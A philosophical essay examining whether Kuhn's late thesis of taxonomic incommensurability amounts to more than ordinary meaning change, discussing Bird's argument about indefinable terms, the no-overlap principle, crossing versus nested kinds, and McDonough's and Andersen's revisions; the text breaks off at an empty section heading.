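# Whether Kuhn's taxonomic incommensurability is more than ordinary meaning change

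## Kuhn's late thesis and the charge against it

Incommensurability is a relation that some philosophers of science claim to find between successive or rival scientific theories. The word comes from Greek geometry, where two lengths, such as the side and diagonal of a square, are incommensurable if no unit goes into both a whole number of times. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both applied the word to theories in print in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* recounts that many readers took them to be attacking the rationality of science. Kuhn spent much of the rest of his life restating what he had meant. The version he reached in his last fifteen years, called taxonomic incommensurability, is the thesis that exact translation fails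 between two theories whose systems of kind terms, words such as "planet" or "gold", cut across each other. A persistent criticism is that this thesis describes nothing more than the ordinary changes of meaning that words undergo all the time, inside science and out.

### How the claim narrowed

Kuhn's incommensurability thesis in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) combined three claims about scientists on opposite sides of a revolution: they disagree about which problems a theory must solve, give different meanings to the words they share, and even see different things when they look in the same direction. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, shows that Kuhn had limited the thesis to differences of meaning by about 1970, and by 1983 to a "local" version about small clusters of interdefined terms. The restriction to kind terms came last. Hoyningen-Huene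 (1998), in *On Thomas Kuhn's Philosophical Significance*, explains that Kuhn abandoned the claim about perception partly because a sudden change in how a picture looks happens to one person, whereas a revolution happens to a community. Sankey (1998), in *Taxonomic incommensurability*, calls the outcome a "major transformation". Kuhn insisted that the local version was the original one, and McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, agrees with him.

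### The terms of the dispute

A kind term is a word for a sort of thing, stuff or situation that supports general expectations about its members. "Dog" and "liquid" are kind terms, but "Jupiter" is not, because it names a single body. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, included artificial and social kinds along with natural ones. As a rough grammatical test, he proposed that kind terms in English are the nouns that take the indefinite article, alone ("a dog") or inside a phrase ("a gold ring"). Many words pass this test. A more demanding requirement is that kinds be projectible, meaning that their observed members are a sound basis for expectations about unobserved ones. For example, a goldsmith who has melted a few samples of gold has a fair idea of how the next one will behave.

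Kuhn calls the structured vocabulary of kind terms that a scientific community shares a "lexicon". Its structure comes from how people learn the terms, in groups and by contrast. Nobody masters "liquid" without "solid" and "gas". Hoyningen-Huene's son learned the German words for truck, bus and tram at about twenty months. His parents never defined the words and only confirmed or corrected his guesses. He had to learn how buses resemble one another and how they differ from trams. Two speakers may rely on different clues, one on shape and another on engine noise, and still classify the vehicles identically. For Kuhn, members of a community need only have lexicons with the same structure.

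One rule governs that structure. The extension of a term is the set of things to which it applies, and under the no-overlap principle two kind terms may share members only if one kind contains the other. With E(A) for the extension of A, any two kind terms A and B in the same lexicon must satisfy one of these conditions:

- E(A) ∩ E(B) = ∅ (the kinds have no member in common), as with dogs and cats;
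- E(A) ⊆ E(B) or E(B) ⊆ E(A) (one kind lies wholly inside the other), as with dogs and mammals.

Kuhn based the rule on projectibility. Anything in the overlap of two kinds would be subject to two sets of expectations, which conflict in the cases that interested him. He thought that a community that met an animal that was both a dog and a cat would have to redraw part of its classification, because adding a word would not be enough. He mentioned the duck-billed platypus as a more realistic example.

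Philosophers of language distinguish a term's sense, which is how it presents or describes its object, from its reference, which is what it picks out. In a classic example from the German logician Gottlob Frege, "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. A kind term can likewise change its sense while keeping its extension, or change both.

Kuhn himself drew the other distinction, between translation and interpretation, which everyday speech lumps together. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that he and Feyerabend had both thought it impossible to define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Translation, in his usage, replaces expressions with equivalents already in one's language. It need not go word for word, but it must leave the meanings in the receiving language unchanged. Interpretation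 means learning the other language. A historian who works at an old text until it makes sense, as Kuhn had done with Aristotle's physics, has interpreted it, but may still find no modern sentence that matches a given sentence in the text. The paper's abstract describes interpretation of an older theory as possible and essential, and translation as neither.

Kuhn stated the thesis most bluntly in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, where he wrote that incommensurability "equals untranslatability". In the same essay he granted that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything a speaker of another can say. His late thesis therefore allows scientists on opposite sides of a revolution to understand each other. A scientist who crosses over becomes bilingual and must remember at every moment which community's vocabulary is in use.

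### The word "planet"

Kuhn's astronomical example shows the definitions at work. In the Earth-centred astronomy of Ptolemy, the planets were the bodies that wander against the background of fixed stars. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth one of the bodies that travel around it. The membership of the kind changed as follows:

- before Copernicus: Sun, Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn;
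- after Copernicus: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn.

Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn appear in both lists. The Sun and the Moon appear only in the older list and the Earth only in the newer one, so the two kinds overlap and neither contains the other. A single lexicon that held both as kind terms would violate the no-overlap principle. Sankey adds in *Incommensurability* that the Ptolemaic kind includes members of three Copernican kinds: planet, sun and satellite.

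"Planets travel around the sun" is a Copernican statement. If "planet" has its Ptolemaic extension, which includes the Sun and excludes the Earth, the sentence implies that the Sun travels around itself and omits the Earth's motion, which was the new claim. Changing the verb or the facts will not fix this, because the problem is the term "planet". Kuhn thought a speaker could not keep both kinds in use, and Mars, which belongs to both, shows why. It should go around the Earth as a Ptolemaic planet and around the Sun as a Copernican one.

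A reader may object that the two lists above are both in modern English and can be written side by side. Kuhn accepted this, since identifying the members of an old kind is part of interpreting an old text. But he denied that a Copernican could add the old word to the Copernican lexicon as a kind term, with its expectations intact, and still use the new word. A list of seven bodies is not a kind term, because it gives no basis for expecting anything of an eighth. How much the example proves therefore depends on whether a faithful translation must preserve a term's status as a kind term as well as its extension.

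### What Kuhn kept of the older thesis

Sankey breaks the older, more alarming thesis into steps. Two theories are incommensurable in this sense if and only if:

1. the vocabulary of the theories varies in meaning;
2. translation between the theories fails;
3. as a result, no one can compare the content of the theories.

Step 1 rests on the idea that even the terms scientists use to report observations take their meaning from a theory, so a new theory gives them new meanings. Step 3 is meant to follow because, without translation, no claim made in one theory asserts or denies what a claim made in the other asserts. It then becomes hard to see how the two theories are rivals, or how moving from one to the other could bring anyone closer to the truth.

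The inference from step 1 to step 2 is weaker than it looks because, as Sankey points out, a vocabulary can change its meaning and still be translatable. If chemists agreed tomorrow to swap the words "acid" and "base", both words would have new meanings, but anyone could translate the old textbooks by swapping them back. The lack of a matching word doesn't by itself prevent translation either, because a phrase can often replace it. Translation fails only if one theory lacks the means to define a term of the other. In his writings of around 1970, Kuhn sometimes infers incommensurability from changed meanings without showing that this requirement is met.

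The late Kuhn kept step 1 but applied it only to local groups of kind terms. He also kept step 2, and the no-overlap principle gave him the missing argument for it. Translation fails where a kind from one lexicon would cut across kinds already in the other. He rejected step 3 as a general claim. Most words that two theories share keep their meanings, and in a 1983 passage that McDowell quotes, Kuhn called those words a sufficient basis for the comparisons relevant to theory choice. He had already complained in 1976 that readers took "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable", although the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable and geometers can still compare them to any precision they like.

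Kuhn did keep part of step 3. He continued to deny that theories can be compared in the way he had earlier called "point-by-point", where one theory affirms exactly the statement that the other denies and observation decides between them. Such a comparison needs both statements in one language, and the no-overlap principle rules that out in the area of conflict. He also concluded that there is no common scale on which to rank Aristotle's claims about motion and modern ones by their closeness to the truth. Sankey accepts the translation failure but rejects the conclusion, because terms with different meanings may still refer to the same things. Kuhn thus still drew consequences from his late thesis, though fewer than before, and critics dispute those that remain.

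### Ordinary meaning change

Scientific terms also change in more ordinary ways, such as by gaining a new description. When Karl von Frisch worked out that honeybees signal the direction of food by dancing, entomologists gained a new way of describing honeybees. If the sense of a term includes what its users standardly say of its objects, the sense of "honeybee" changed. But the word still applied to the same insects, so its extension did not change, and a translator of an older treatise on bees can leave the word alone. Sankey makes the general point that a change of description need not change reference, provided that the old and new descriptions are true of the same things.

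Another ordinary change is the subdivision of a category. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, reproduces a branch of the standard zoological tree in which the chelicerates, a division of the arthropods, split into sea spiders, horseshoe crabs and arachnids. If zoologists had only the word "chelicerate" and then introduced the three narrower terms, each new kind would fall wholly inside the old one and share no member with the other two, so the no-overlap principle would still hold. This is enrichment, in which a language gains a new term while its existing terms keep their meanings, and the zoologists could still say everything they could say before.

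By Kuhn's stated criterion, the honeybee and the chelicerates fall outside the thesis and the planets fall inside it. He said explicitly that the differences that produce incommensurability are "not any old differences". The criterion is incomplete, though. Besides overlap, Kuhn listed violations of the "kind-label condition", which concerns whether a term counts as a kind term at all, and of a restriction on hierarchies that he said he could not spell out there. A critic who says that taxonomic incommensurability reduces to ordinary meaning change must hold that this apparent boundary fails somewhere or that its location does not matter.

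### Three charges in one

"It reduces to ordinary meaning change" can mean at least three things, and a reply to one of them may leave the others standing.

The charge of universality is that every conceptual revision satisfies the thesis. If so, the contrast between planets and honeybees is an illusion, because a careful look at the honeybee, or at any new term, will reveal the same failure of translation. Kuhn's own illustrations lend the charge some support. In 1990 he explained untranslatability with an example from the linguist John Lyons. No single French statement covers all and only the situations in which "the cat sat on the mat" is true, because French divides floor coverings differently, among *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and others. That difference arose without a scientific revolution. But the example shows only that the condition is common. Since the charge is that every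 conceptual revision meets the condition, one clear case that fails it would refute the charge.

The charge of demarcation is that nothing distinguishes the revolutionary cases. This threatens Kuhn's 1990 proposal to redraw his distinction between normal and revolutionary science as one between developments that do not require local taxonomic change and developments that do. Even if the honeybee falls outside the thesis, kinds that cut across one another might be routine in normal science. McDonough argues that they are, and that a single science at a single time is full of them. In the periodic table, the family of elements that runs from nitrogen to bismuth contains both nonmetals and metals, while most metals belong to other families, so "metal" and the name of that family overlap with neither containing the other. If so, overlap alone cannot identify a revolution. Sankey (2016), in *The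 Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, goes further and denies that there is any "phenomenon" of incommensurability for Kuhn and Feyerabend to have discovered. Settling the charge requires historical cases rather than definitions, and a way of telling which cases count as revolutions that does not already assume Kuhn's answer.

The charge of idleness is that nothing of interest follows from the thesis. A critic can press it while conceding that exact translation fails in scientific revolutions and only there. If people can learn both vocabularies and weigh the two theories against each other, the failure may only inconvenience translators. Sankey's position is close to this. He finds the late thesis entirely compatible with the view that successive theories describe the same world and may improve on each other's descriptions of it. A defender must name a consequence that Kuhn's bilingual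 cannot avoid, and derive it from the untranslatability itself.

The universality charge, if it holds, establishes part of the demarcation charge, because a condition that every revision meets cannot pick out the revolutions, although something else about them might. The demarcation charge can also succeed without universality. The idleness charge follows from neither, so critics who move from "this happens all the time" to "this does not matter" need an argument for that step. If every revision of a concept did make some statements untranslatable, that would be a surprising fact about ordinary meaning change, and Kuhn's mistake would have been to look for it only in revolutions.

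## Bird's argument that almost any new term satisfies the thesis

Alexander Bird, a British philosopher of science, gave the simplest argument for the charge of universality. *Kuhn, Nominalism, and Empiricism* (Bird 2003) argues mainly that one form of scepticism about scientific theories commits its holders to incommensurability. Bird added, almost in passing, that taxonomic incommensurability is a weak relation that is easy to satisfy, and he gave a method for producing examples of it.

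### A language with one word missing

The recipe needs only one language and one well-chosen word:

1. Take a language L containing a term t that has no synonym in L.
2. Suppose also that nobody can define t in the rest of L, by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it that do not lead back to t.
3. Remove t from L and call what remains L*.
4. By step 1, L* has no word that means what t means, and by step 2 it has no phrase that does. So t has no translation in L*.
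5. Taxonomic incommensurability is a failure of translation between taxonomies, so L is incommensurable with respect to L*.

For Bird, a translation must be either a single term with the same meaning or a simple compound of terms, such as "A and B" or "A or B". One may be able to explain t at length in L*, but he agrees with Kuhn that an explanation is not always a translation.

"Tulip" is an everyday example. If English lost the word and its botanical synonym *Tulipa*, speakers could still point at tulips, draw them and describe them at length, but they would have no phrase that means "tulip". "A spring flower with a cup-shaped bloom that grows from a bulb" also fits many crocuses, and it leaves out tulips whose petals open into a star. By contrast, speakers who lost the word "grandmother" could still say "mother of a parent".

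English acquired the word "tulip" in the sixteenth century, and by this argument English with the word is incommensurable with respect to English without it. The subdivision of the chelicerates also satisfies the thesis if the three new terms can't be defined. The honeybee case does not, since entomologists who learned about the bees' dance added no word. The argument therefore covers revisions that introduce an indefinable term, and how widely it applies depends on how many terms are indefinable.

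### Why most words resist definition

Bird uses "atomic expressions" for the terms of a language that meet the conditions on t. He recounts that analytic philosophers between the two world wars thought a language had few of them. People learned a small stock of basic words by having someone point to examples, and philosophers hoped to define everything else from that stock, including the theoretical vocabulary of science. Words for dispositions, such as "soluble", were an early problem for this plan. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, so calling it soluble is not equivalent to reporting what observers have seen it do.

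Three later lines of thought persuaded Bird that atomic expressions are the rule. W. V. O. Quine attacked the distinction between statements true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Without that distinction, nobody can say when two expressions are exactly synonymous, and Bird infers that every expression becomes atomic. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things people call games share no common feature and resemble one another as members of a family do. Even a long list of alternatives would not define "game", because speakers will extend the word to new activities they find similar to some of the old ones. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a kind term such as "gold" gets its reference partly through contact with samples. The term applies to whatever is of the same kind as the samples, and no description speakers associate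 with it captures this.

These arguments cover different words. Quine's applies to every word, even "grandmother", but only for those who accept his attack on synonymy. Wittgenstein's does not apply to "triangle". The argument from Kripke and Putnam suits Bird's purpose best because it concerns kind terms, the class to which Kuhn restricted his thesis. A reader who rejects Quine's argument can therefore still grant that most kind terms are atomic.

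Kuhn would have granted it too. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he wrote that definition plays a negligible part in how physics students learn "force", "mass" and "weight". They learn from examples, such as a stretched spring, and from laws that contain the new words. In his account, some students take Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, as fixing what mass is, and then learn the law of gravity as an empirical discovery. Others do the reverse. Both groups apply "mass" to the same things, but neither law serves as a definition for the whole community.

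Bird defines "atomic" by a term's relation to the rest of its own language. An atomic expression may still be easy to translate into a foreign language, as Kuhn said of "gold", which occupies nearly the same position in every lexicon and has the German counterpart *Gold*. Bird concludes that we should expect the terms of one theory's taxonomy to be incommensurable with those of a competing theory. This follows only if the competing theory has no counterpart for the term, as when one theory posits a kind that the other does not.

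### From a daring claim to a commonplace

Bird also argues that Kuhn's thesis became less remarkable partly because other philosophers' views changed. When Kuhn was working on *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, untranslatability looked daring and worrying because the philosophy of the time led people to expect definitions. By the time he settled on the taxonomic version, most philosophers accepted that a new term will usually have no exact translation into the rest of its language.

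Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, gives evidence of how people viewed translation before Kuhn. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, looked for general rules for turning statements about one thing into statements about more basic things, and required only that the rules preserve truth value. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that scientists in every country wrote in almost the same language. People expected translators to fail with poetry, and Kuhn said that they fail with scientific texts too.

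The change was less abrupt than Bird's contrast between the 1950s and 2003 suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the standard view when Kuhn wrote *Structure* already denied that theoretical statements reduce to observational ones. Theoretical statements have observable consequences only in combination, and words like "soluble" were still hard to define in observational terms. But the standard view did preserve an observation language that scientists with different theories could share. Kuhn more radically argued that theory affects the meaning of observation terms as well. His late thesis concerns only local clusters of kind terms, so it restores much of that shared language. Bird is therefore right that the late thesis is tame by later standards, partly because Kuhn had withdrawn the part that shocked people most.

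### Too few translations or too many

In a footnote, Bird recasts the argument as a dilemma about what "translation" means. If a translation must be strictly synonymous with the original, then, given Quine's doubts about synonymy, no term in any language translates any term in another, and incommensurability is trivially true. If a looser match is enough, Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation implies that there are many translations, but Kuhn needs there to be none.

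Quine imagined a linguist compiling a translation manual for an unknown language from the speakers' behaviour alone. A speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist can translate this as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part" if she makes compensating changes elsewhere in the manual. Quine concluded that rival manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact makes one of them uniquely correct.

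Work by the philosopher of science Mohammad Mahdi Hatef supports the "too few" side of the dilemma. Hatef draws two conditions for untranslatability from Kuhn's work and finds that accepting them would severely limit what anyone could translate. Hatef also finds a tension in the standards that Kuhn's critics propose instead.

Kuhn had already answered Quine's claim that there are too many translations. He thought that most or all of Quine's arguments could equally well support the conclusion that there is often no translation at all. In his view, anyone who accepts those arguments must give up either the traditional notion of meaning or the assumption that anything expressible in one language is expressible in every other. Quine took the assumption for granted, so he gave up the traditional notion of meaning. Kuhn's answer is good, though limited. Quine can construct rivals to a translation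 manual that works, but that does not establish that a working manual exists.

Kuhn still has to supply a standard of translation looser than synonymy. *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes translation as using a manual to exchange strings of words, with allowance for context, so that truth values stay the same. Some of Bird's atomic expressions are translatable by that standard. Chemists have no definition of "gold" in Bird's sense, but they can replace the word with "the substance with atomic number 79" and leave the truth of nearly all ordinary statements about gold unchanged. But the standard is too loose for Kuhn's own example, since replacing "planets" with a list of seven heavenly bodies preserves the truth value of many Ptolemaic statements.

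His remark about "gold" suggests a stricter standard, that a translation must occupy an equivalent position in the other lexicon. This standard avoids both sides of the dilemma, since *Gold* translates "gold" without being an exact synonym, and the Ptolemaic "planet" has no counterpart in Copernican astronomy. But it also requires a translator to preserve the structure of the taxonomy. Translation between taxonomies with different structures then fails almost by definition, so a critic can call the thesis trivial for a new reason.

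Kindi avoids the dilemma by denying that translation is all or nothing. She reads Kuhn as sharing Wittgenstein's view that concepts are open-ended, so a translator has no fixed content to carry across intact. Wittgenstein compared translation to finding a joke in one language that can stand in for a joke in another, which people can do without a systematic method. This seems true of what translators do. It also means that nothing in principle prevents translation between incommensurable theories, so a defender who adopts Kindi's view must drop Kuhn's statement that incommensurability equals untranslatability.

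### Putting the word back

The obvious remedy is for speakers of L* to add t. English speakers did this with "tulip", which was enrichment in the terms of the previous section. The new kind fell inside "flower" and outside "rose" and "daisy", and everything people had previously said about flowers, roses and daisies kept its meaning.

Kuhn denied that enriching a lexicon can repair the translation failures he had in mind. He opened *Dubbing and Redubbing* by claiming that a modern lexicon cannot render certain older statements even after a historian adds selected terms from the older one. The obstacle is the no-overlap principle, which Kuhn illustrated with the platypus. McDonough takes Kuhn to hold that the foreign terms cannot be added, as does Sankey in a 1998 article that Bird cites. Kuhn's thesis clearly includes the claim that overlap prevents adding a term, whether or not that claim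 is true.

Bird's first definition, which leaves this condition out, says that two theories are taxonomically incommensurable when there is no straightforward translation between their taxonomies. L and L* satisfy it. A page later he gives a stricter version, on which nobody can translate the taxonomies into each other "or into some shared taxonomy". L and L* fail this version because L contains every word of L* as well as t, so L is itself the shared taxonomy. They also fail the definition in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, where Kuhn required that no common language be able to express both theories in full, and that each theory contain statements that no language adequate to the other can express. The second requirement needs failure in both directions, and removing "tulip" causes it in only one.

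The recipe cannot produce a case of Kuhn's kind from any word. Suppose the kind terms of L obey the no-overlap principle. Then those of L* do too, since removing a word cannot create an overlap. Adding t to L* gives L again, which obeys the principle by assumption.

Definition and enrichment are therefore separate matters, and a term can pass one test and fail the other:

| Term | Vocabulary that lacks it | Can its speakers define the term? | Can they add it as a kind term beside their own? |
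|---|---|---|---|
| "grandmother" | English without the word | Yes | Yes |
| "tulip" | English without the word | No | Yes |
| "grue" | Ordinary colour words | Yes | No, according to Kuhn |
| Ptolemaic "planet" | Copernican astronomy | No, according to Kuhn | No, according to Kuhn |

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the term "grue", which applies to things examined before a chosen date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Anyone with ordinary colour words can define it, and Kuhn agreed that translation between the two colour vocabularies is possible. But "grue" is not projectible. Even if every emerald examined so far is grue, that is no reason to expect emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Kuhn thought philosophers must keep such terms apart from their working vocabulary, and that historians must do the same with terms they recover from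 old texts.

A critic can use Kuhn's theory of meaning against the reply from enrichment. Kuhn held that words, with occasional exceptions, have meaning only through their associations with neighbouring words, and that a change in the use of one normally changes the use of the others. If knowing the meaning of "rose" includes knowing what roses contrast with, then the arrival of "tulip" slightly changed the meaning of "rose", and every new word changes the vocabulary it joins. The defender then has to say which changes count, and can appeal to Kuhn's view that members of a community need share only the structure of their lexicon. On this answer, adding "tulip" does not count, because it left the relations of inclusion and exclusion among the older flower words as they were.

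That answer depends on the vocabulary to which the new word is added. Suppose that gardeners had been calling tulips lilies before they adopted the word "tulip". They could have treated tulips as a kind of lily, which would still be enrichment, or they could have stopped calling tulips lilies, which would have changed the extension of the existing term "lily".

Bird's own chemical example differs from the tulip example. Around 1800 the French chemists Claude-Louis Berthollet and Joseph-Louis Proust both spoke of "compounds" and "mixtures". Berthollet called the product of a chemical reaction a compound, and he took effervescence, heat, light or a change of state as signs of a reaction. Proust required a compound to contain its constituents in constant proportions. A solution that gave off heat as it formed, and that chemists could make in a continuous range of strengths, was therefore a compound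 for Berthollet and a mixture for Proust. Water was a compound for both, and sand stirred into iron filings was a mixture for both. Berthollet's compounds and Proust's mixtures thus overlap without either kind containing the other. If the no-overlap principle holds, no chemist could have added Berthollet's "compound" to Proust's vocabulary as a further kind term.

Once the condition on enrichment is restored, it is no longer true that almost any new term satisfies the thesis. But Bird's argument still refutes the claim that incommensurability is just untranslatability, because that claim would make the introduction of the word "tulip" a case of incommensurability. Untranslatability alone therefore does not distinguish a scientific revolution from the ordinary growth of a vocabulary.

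Adding Kuhn's condition doesn't confine the thesis to revolutions either, as his example of French floor coverings shows. French speakers use *tapis* for some of the things English speakers call mats, and also for large carpets, which English speakers would not call mats. A doormat is a *paillasson*, not a *tapis*. So "mat" and *tapis* overlap without either containing the other, and by Kuhn's rule French speakers could not add "mat" to their language as a kind term.

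## Whether overlapping kinds block the import of a concept

Kuhn needs his no-overlap principle to distinguish the Ptolemaic "planet" from "tulip", because untranslatability alone could not distinguish them. He argues that speakers cannot borrow a kind term that overlaps with one of their own, and his argument depends on what they would have to expect of the objects that fall under both terms.

### Two sets of expectations about one object

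Kuhn's argument depends on projectibility, which separates kinds from arbitrary groupings such as the objects in one's visual field, an example in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008). Andersen's *How to recognize intruders in your niche* (2006) explains where expectations about a kind's members come from, using Kuhn's example of a child who learns to tell ducks, geese and swans apart. Some speakers sort the birds by neck and beak, others by colour and beak. Both methods work, and they agree only because the features occur together in nature. A speaker who has recognised a duck by its neck and beak therefore expects it to be brown. For Andersen, these features together form a hypothesis about unexamined birds.

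Kuhn's argument against borrowing an overlapping term runs roughly as follows:

1. Every kind term brings with it expectations about the members of the kind.
2. Suppose that two kinds overlap, that neither contains the other, and that an object x belongs to both.
3. Anyone who uses both words as kind terms must apply both sets of expectations to x.
4. Some of these expectations conflict.
5. So nobody can use both words as kind terms within one language.

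In a 1993 passage that McDowell quotes, Kuhn wrote that something belonging to two overlapping kinds would be subject to "two incompatible natural laws". He allowed in the same passage that communities can sometimes settle a difference by importing concepts, but he excluded overlapping kind terms. His inference that this conflict makes import impossible rests on a rule he described in *The Road Since Structure*, under which people who evaluate statements as true or false may not assert both a statement and its contrary, and anyone who insists on doing so has left the discussion.

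Step 4 does not follow from the others. McDonough discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of arsenic, which is both a mineral and a poison. Many minerals are harmless, and some poisons, such as hemlock, are plants, so the two kinds overlap without either containing the other. A mineralogist expects arsenic to form crystals, a toxicologist expects it to kill, and both are right. Overlap means that two sets of expectations apply to the same object, but it does not by itself make them conflict.

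### Nested kinds and crossing kinds

To see when the conflict arises, suppose that northern and southern miners dig the same four ores, A, B, C and D, and that each community has its own kind terms for them. The table gives two ways their classifications might differ. "Define" here means to build a kind from one's own kinds using "and", "or" and "not".

| | Nested case | Crossing case |
|---|---|---|
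| Northern kinds | {A}, {B}, {C, D} | {A, B}, {C, D} |
| Southern kinds | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | {A}, {B, C}, {D} |
| Southern kinds that northerners cannot define | {C}, {D} | {A}, {B, C}, {D} |
| Northern kinds that southerners cannot define | {A}, {B} | {A, B}, {C, D} |
| Can one tree hold all the kinds? | Yes | No |

In the nested case, all the kinds fit in a single tree, in which {A, B} divides into A and B, and {C, D} divides into C and D. The northern miners cannot define C, because they have no word that separates it from D, and the southern miners cannot define A. Each community can therefore make statements that the other cannot express, which is the two-way failure that Kuhn required in *Dubbing and Redubbing*. Yet either community can adopt the other's terms without changing the extensions of its own. This is refinement, so even two-way untranslatability does not amount to incommensurability.

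In the crossing case, let "greystone" be the northern word for {A, B} and "redstone" the southern word for {B, C}. Both kinds include B, but neither contains the other. The northern miners can form only four sets from their two kinds: the empty set, {A, B}, {C, D} and all four ores together. None of these is redstone. The southern miners can form eight sets, but neither {A, B} nor {C, D} is one of them. No tree can hold all the kinds, because B would have to be on one branch with A and on another with C.

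Suppose the miners find that A resists acid and C dissolves in it, but nobody has tested B. The northerners, who group B with A, expect it to resist acid, while the southerners, who group it with C, expect it to dissolve. Someone who relied on both groupings would expect both outcomes. This is the conflict in step 4, and it depends on the facts about A and C as well as on the overlap. If A and C both resisted acid, the two communities would agree about B.

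Nested kinds can also give rise to different expectations, but speakers can then rely on the narrower kind. Someone who expects swans to be white, but learns that Australian swans are black, can predict that a swan in Australia will be black. The miners cannot do this with B, since neither greystone nor redstone is narrower than the other. This seems to be the best reason for Kuhn to exempt nested kinds.

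### The common refinement

The miners are not limited to the two vocabularies they already have. They could also build a finer one. The common refinement of two classifications is the coarsest classification fine enough that every category of both is a union of its cells. To find it in the crossing case, one takes each northern kind with each southern kind and keeps whatever they share:

- {A, B} ∩ {A} = {A};
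- {A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B};
- {C, D} ∩ {B, C} = {C};
- {C, D} ∩ {D} = {D}.

The other two pairs of kinds have no members in common. With a word for each of the four cells, the miners can define every extension in both systems. Greystone is whatever is A or B, and redstone is whatever is B or C. (In the planet example, the Sun, the Moon and the Earth each get a cell, and the five bodies from Mercury to Saturn share one.) If a translation only has to preserve extensions, crossing kinds can be translated, though into a third vocabulary.

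However, someone has to draw up the refinement, and a northern miner has no kind term that separates B from A. He cannot pick out B until he has learned to recognise redstone or found some new test. The refinement therefore depends on what Kuhn called interpretation and cannot replace it.

It also leaves out which cells each community generalises over. Of the six possible pairs of the four cells, northern miners generalise over {A, B} and {C, D}, southern miners generalise over {B, C}, and nobody generalises over {A, C}, {A, D} or {B, D}. The refinement does not distinguish among these pairs. A miner who had only the refinement, and who learned that A resists acid and C dissolves, would have no reason to expect either result for B. The nested case has the same common refinement, so a list of the cells does not show whether the kinds nest or cross.

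Speakers do not always need a refinement to define a crossing kind. Goodman's "grue" crosses "green". Green emeralds examined before the chosen date are both, green emeralds first examined later are only green, and blue stones first examined later are only grue. "Grue" can still be defined, because its definition uses a date as well as colour words. The northern miners could likewise define redstone if B and C happened to be the only ores found in river beds. A language has many words outside any one taxonomy, and these will often supply the missing distinction.

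### Overlap within one taxonomy and between two

Kuhn applied the no-overlap principle in two settings without distinguishing them, as McDonough points out. His remark that no dog is also a cat concerns kinds within a single taxonomy, while his discussion of the planets concerns kinds from two taxonomies. McDonough calls the rules for these settings the "no-internal-overlap principle" and the "no-external-overlap principle". If every taxonomy must form a tree, the external rule follows from the internal one, because a taxonomy that imported a kind partly overlapping one of its own would no longer be a tree. McDonough denies that scientific taxonomies must form trees, and proposes dropping the internal rule and keeping the external one.

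He argues that scientists routinely work with overlapping kinds within a single science. Besides the metals and the families of the periodic table, he cites the biological kinds "mammal", "carnivore" and "female", which cut across one another.

McDonough illustrates external overlap with letters, but his example does not fit his description. One system has the kinds {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and the other has {A, B}, {C} and {D}. A fifth letter, E, belongs to the whole domain but to no smaller kind. He describes the two systems as crosscutting and concludes that importing one system's kinds into the other would break the hierarchy. But these are the kinds of the nested case above, and they all fit in one tree. The mistake does not undermine his distinction, which the crossing case does illustrate, but it shows how easily a difference between two classifications can be mistaken for a conflict.

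Defenders of the internal rule can try to narrow it. Hacking, who also thought that scientific kinds form trees, proposed counting only what John Stuart Mill called real kinds, about which there is almost no end of things to discover. He meant this to exclude poisons. McDonough answers that metals are a real kind if anything is, so most of the counterexamples remain.

A more promising restriction applies the rule only within a contrast set, Andersen's term for a group of kinds, such as ducks, geese and swans, that divide up one wider kind. Metals contrast with nonmetals, and the nitrogen family contrasts with the halogens. These are different contrast sets, so the overlap between metals and the nitrogen family does not break the rule.

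This rescue weakens the bar on importing terms, because speakers can now admit a crossing kind by giving it a contrast set of its own. In Kuhn's history of chemistry, for example, chemists until the 1780s treated the differences between solids, liquids and gases as differences of chemical kind, so a liquid that became a gas had to become a different substance. Chemists today use both "liquid" and "H₂O", even though liquid water belongs to both kinds, mercury only to the first and ice only to the second. The overlap is harmless because they now treat the difference between the states as physical, and no longer infer from a sample's being liquid that it differs in chemical kind from a solid.

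McDonough's own proposal goes further in the same direction. If a taxonomy may contain overlapping kinds, overlap with a native kind is no reason to exclude a foreign one. We can then use the external rule to identify taxonomies that cross, but not to explain why speakers of one cannot adopt terms from the other. McDonough doesn't need such an explanation, since he traces the difficulty to presuppositions that people acquire in training, as card players do. But the bar on enrichment distinguished the Ptolemaic "planet" from "tulip", and his version of the thesis no longer includes it.

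Andersen's rule for overlap between fields concerns the features of kinds, whereas McDonough's concerns their members. She argues that scientists in two fields can coexist if any bundle of features in one field and any bundle in the other are either identical or have no features in common. Astrophysicists and health physicists share many kinds concerning nuclei and radiation. Beyond these, astrophysicists study how heavy elements form and health physicists study what radiation does to tissue, so their expectations never clash. Ptolemaic astronomers and astronomers after Kepler were rivals because they agreed on some features of the heavenly bodies but bundled them differently.

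Taken literally, Andersen's rule is too strict. Ornithologists and geologists both deal with brown things, yet their bundles do not compete. Her further condition, that rival bundles support incompatible hypotheses about the same objects, excludes such cases. She adds that several rival bundlings may each have some positive cases and no negative ones, and the miners are in this position until somebody tests B. This standard is easy to meet, since "all emeralds are grue" also meets it before the chosen date. But it shows how two communities could each have evidence for a different way of grouping the same things.

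### Importing a term with a label

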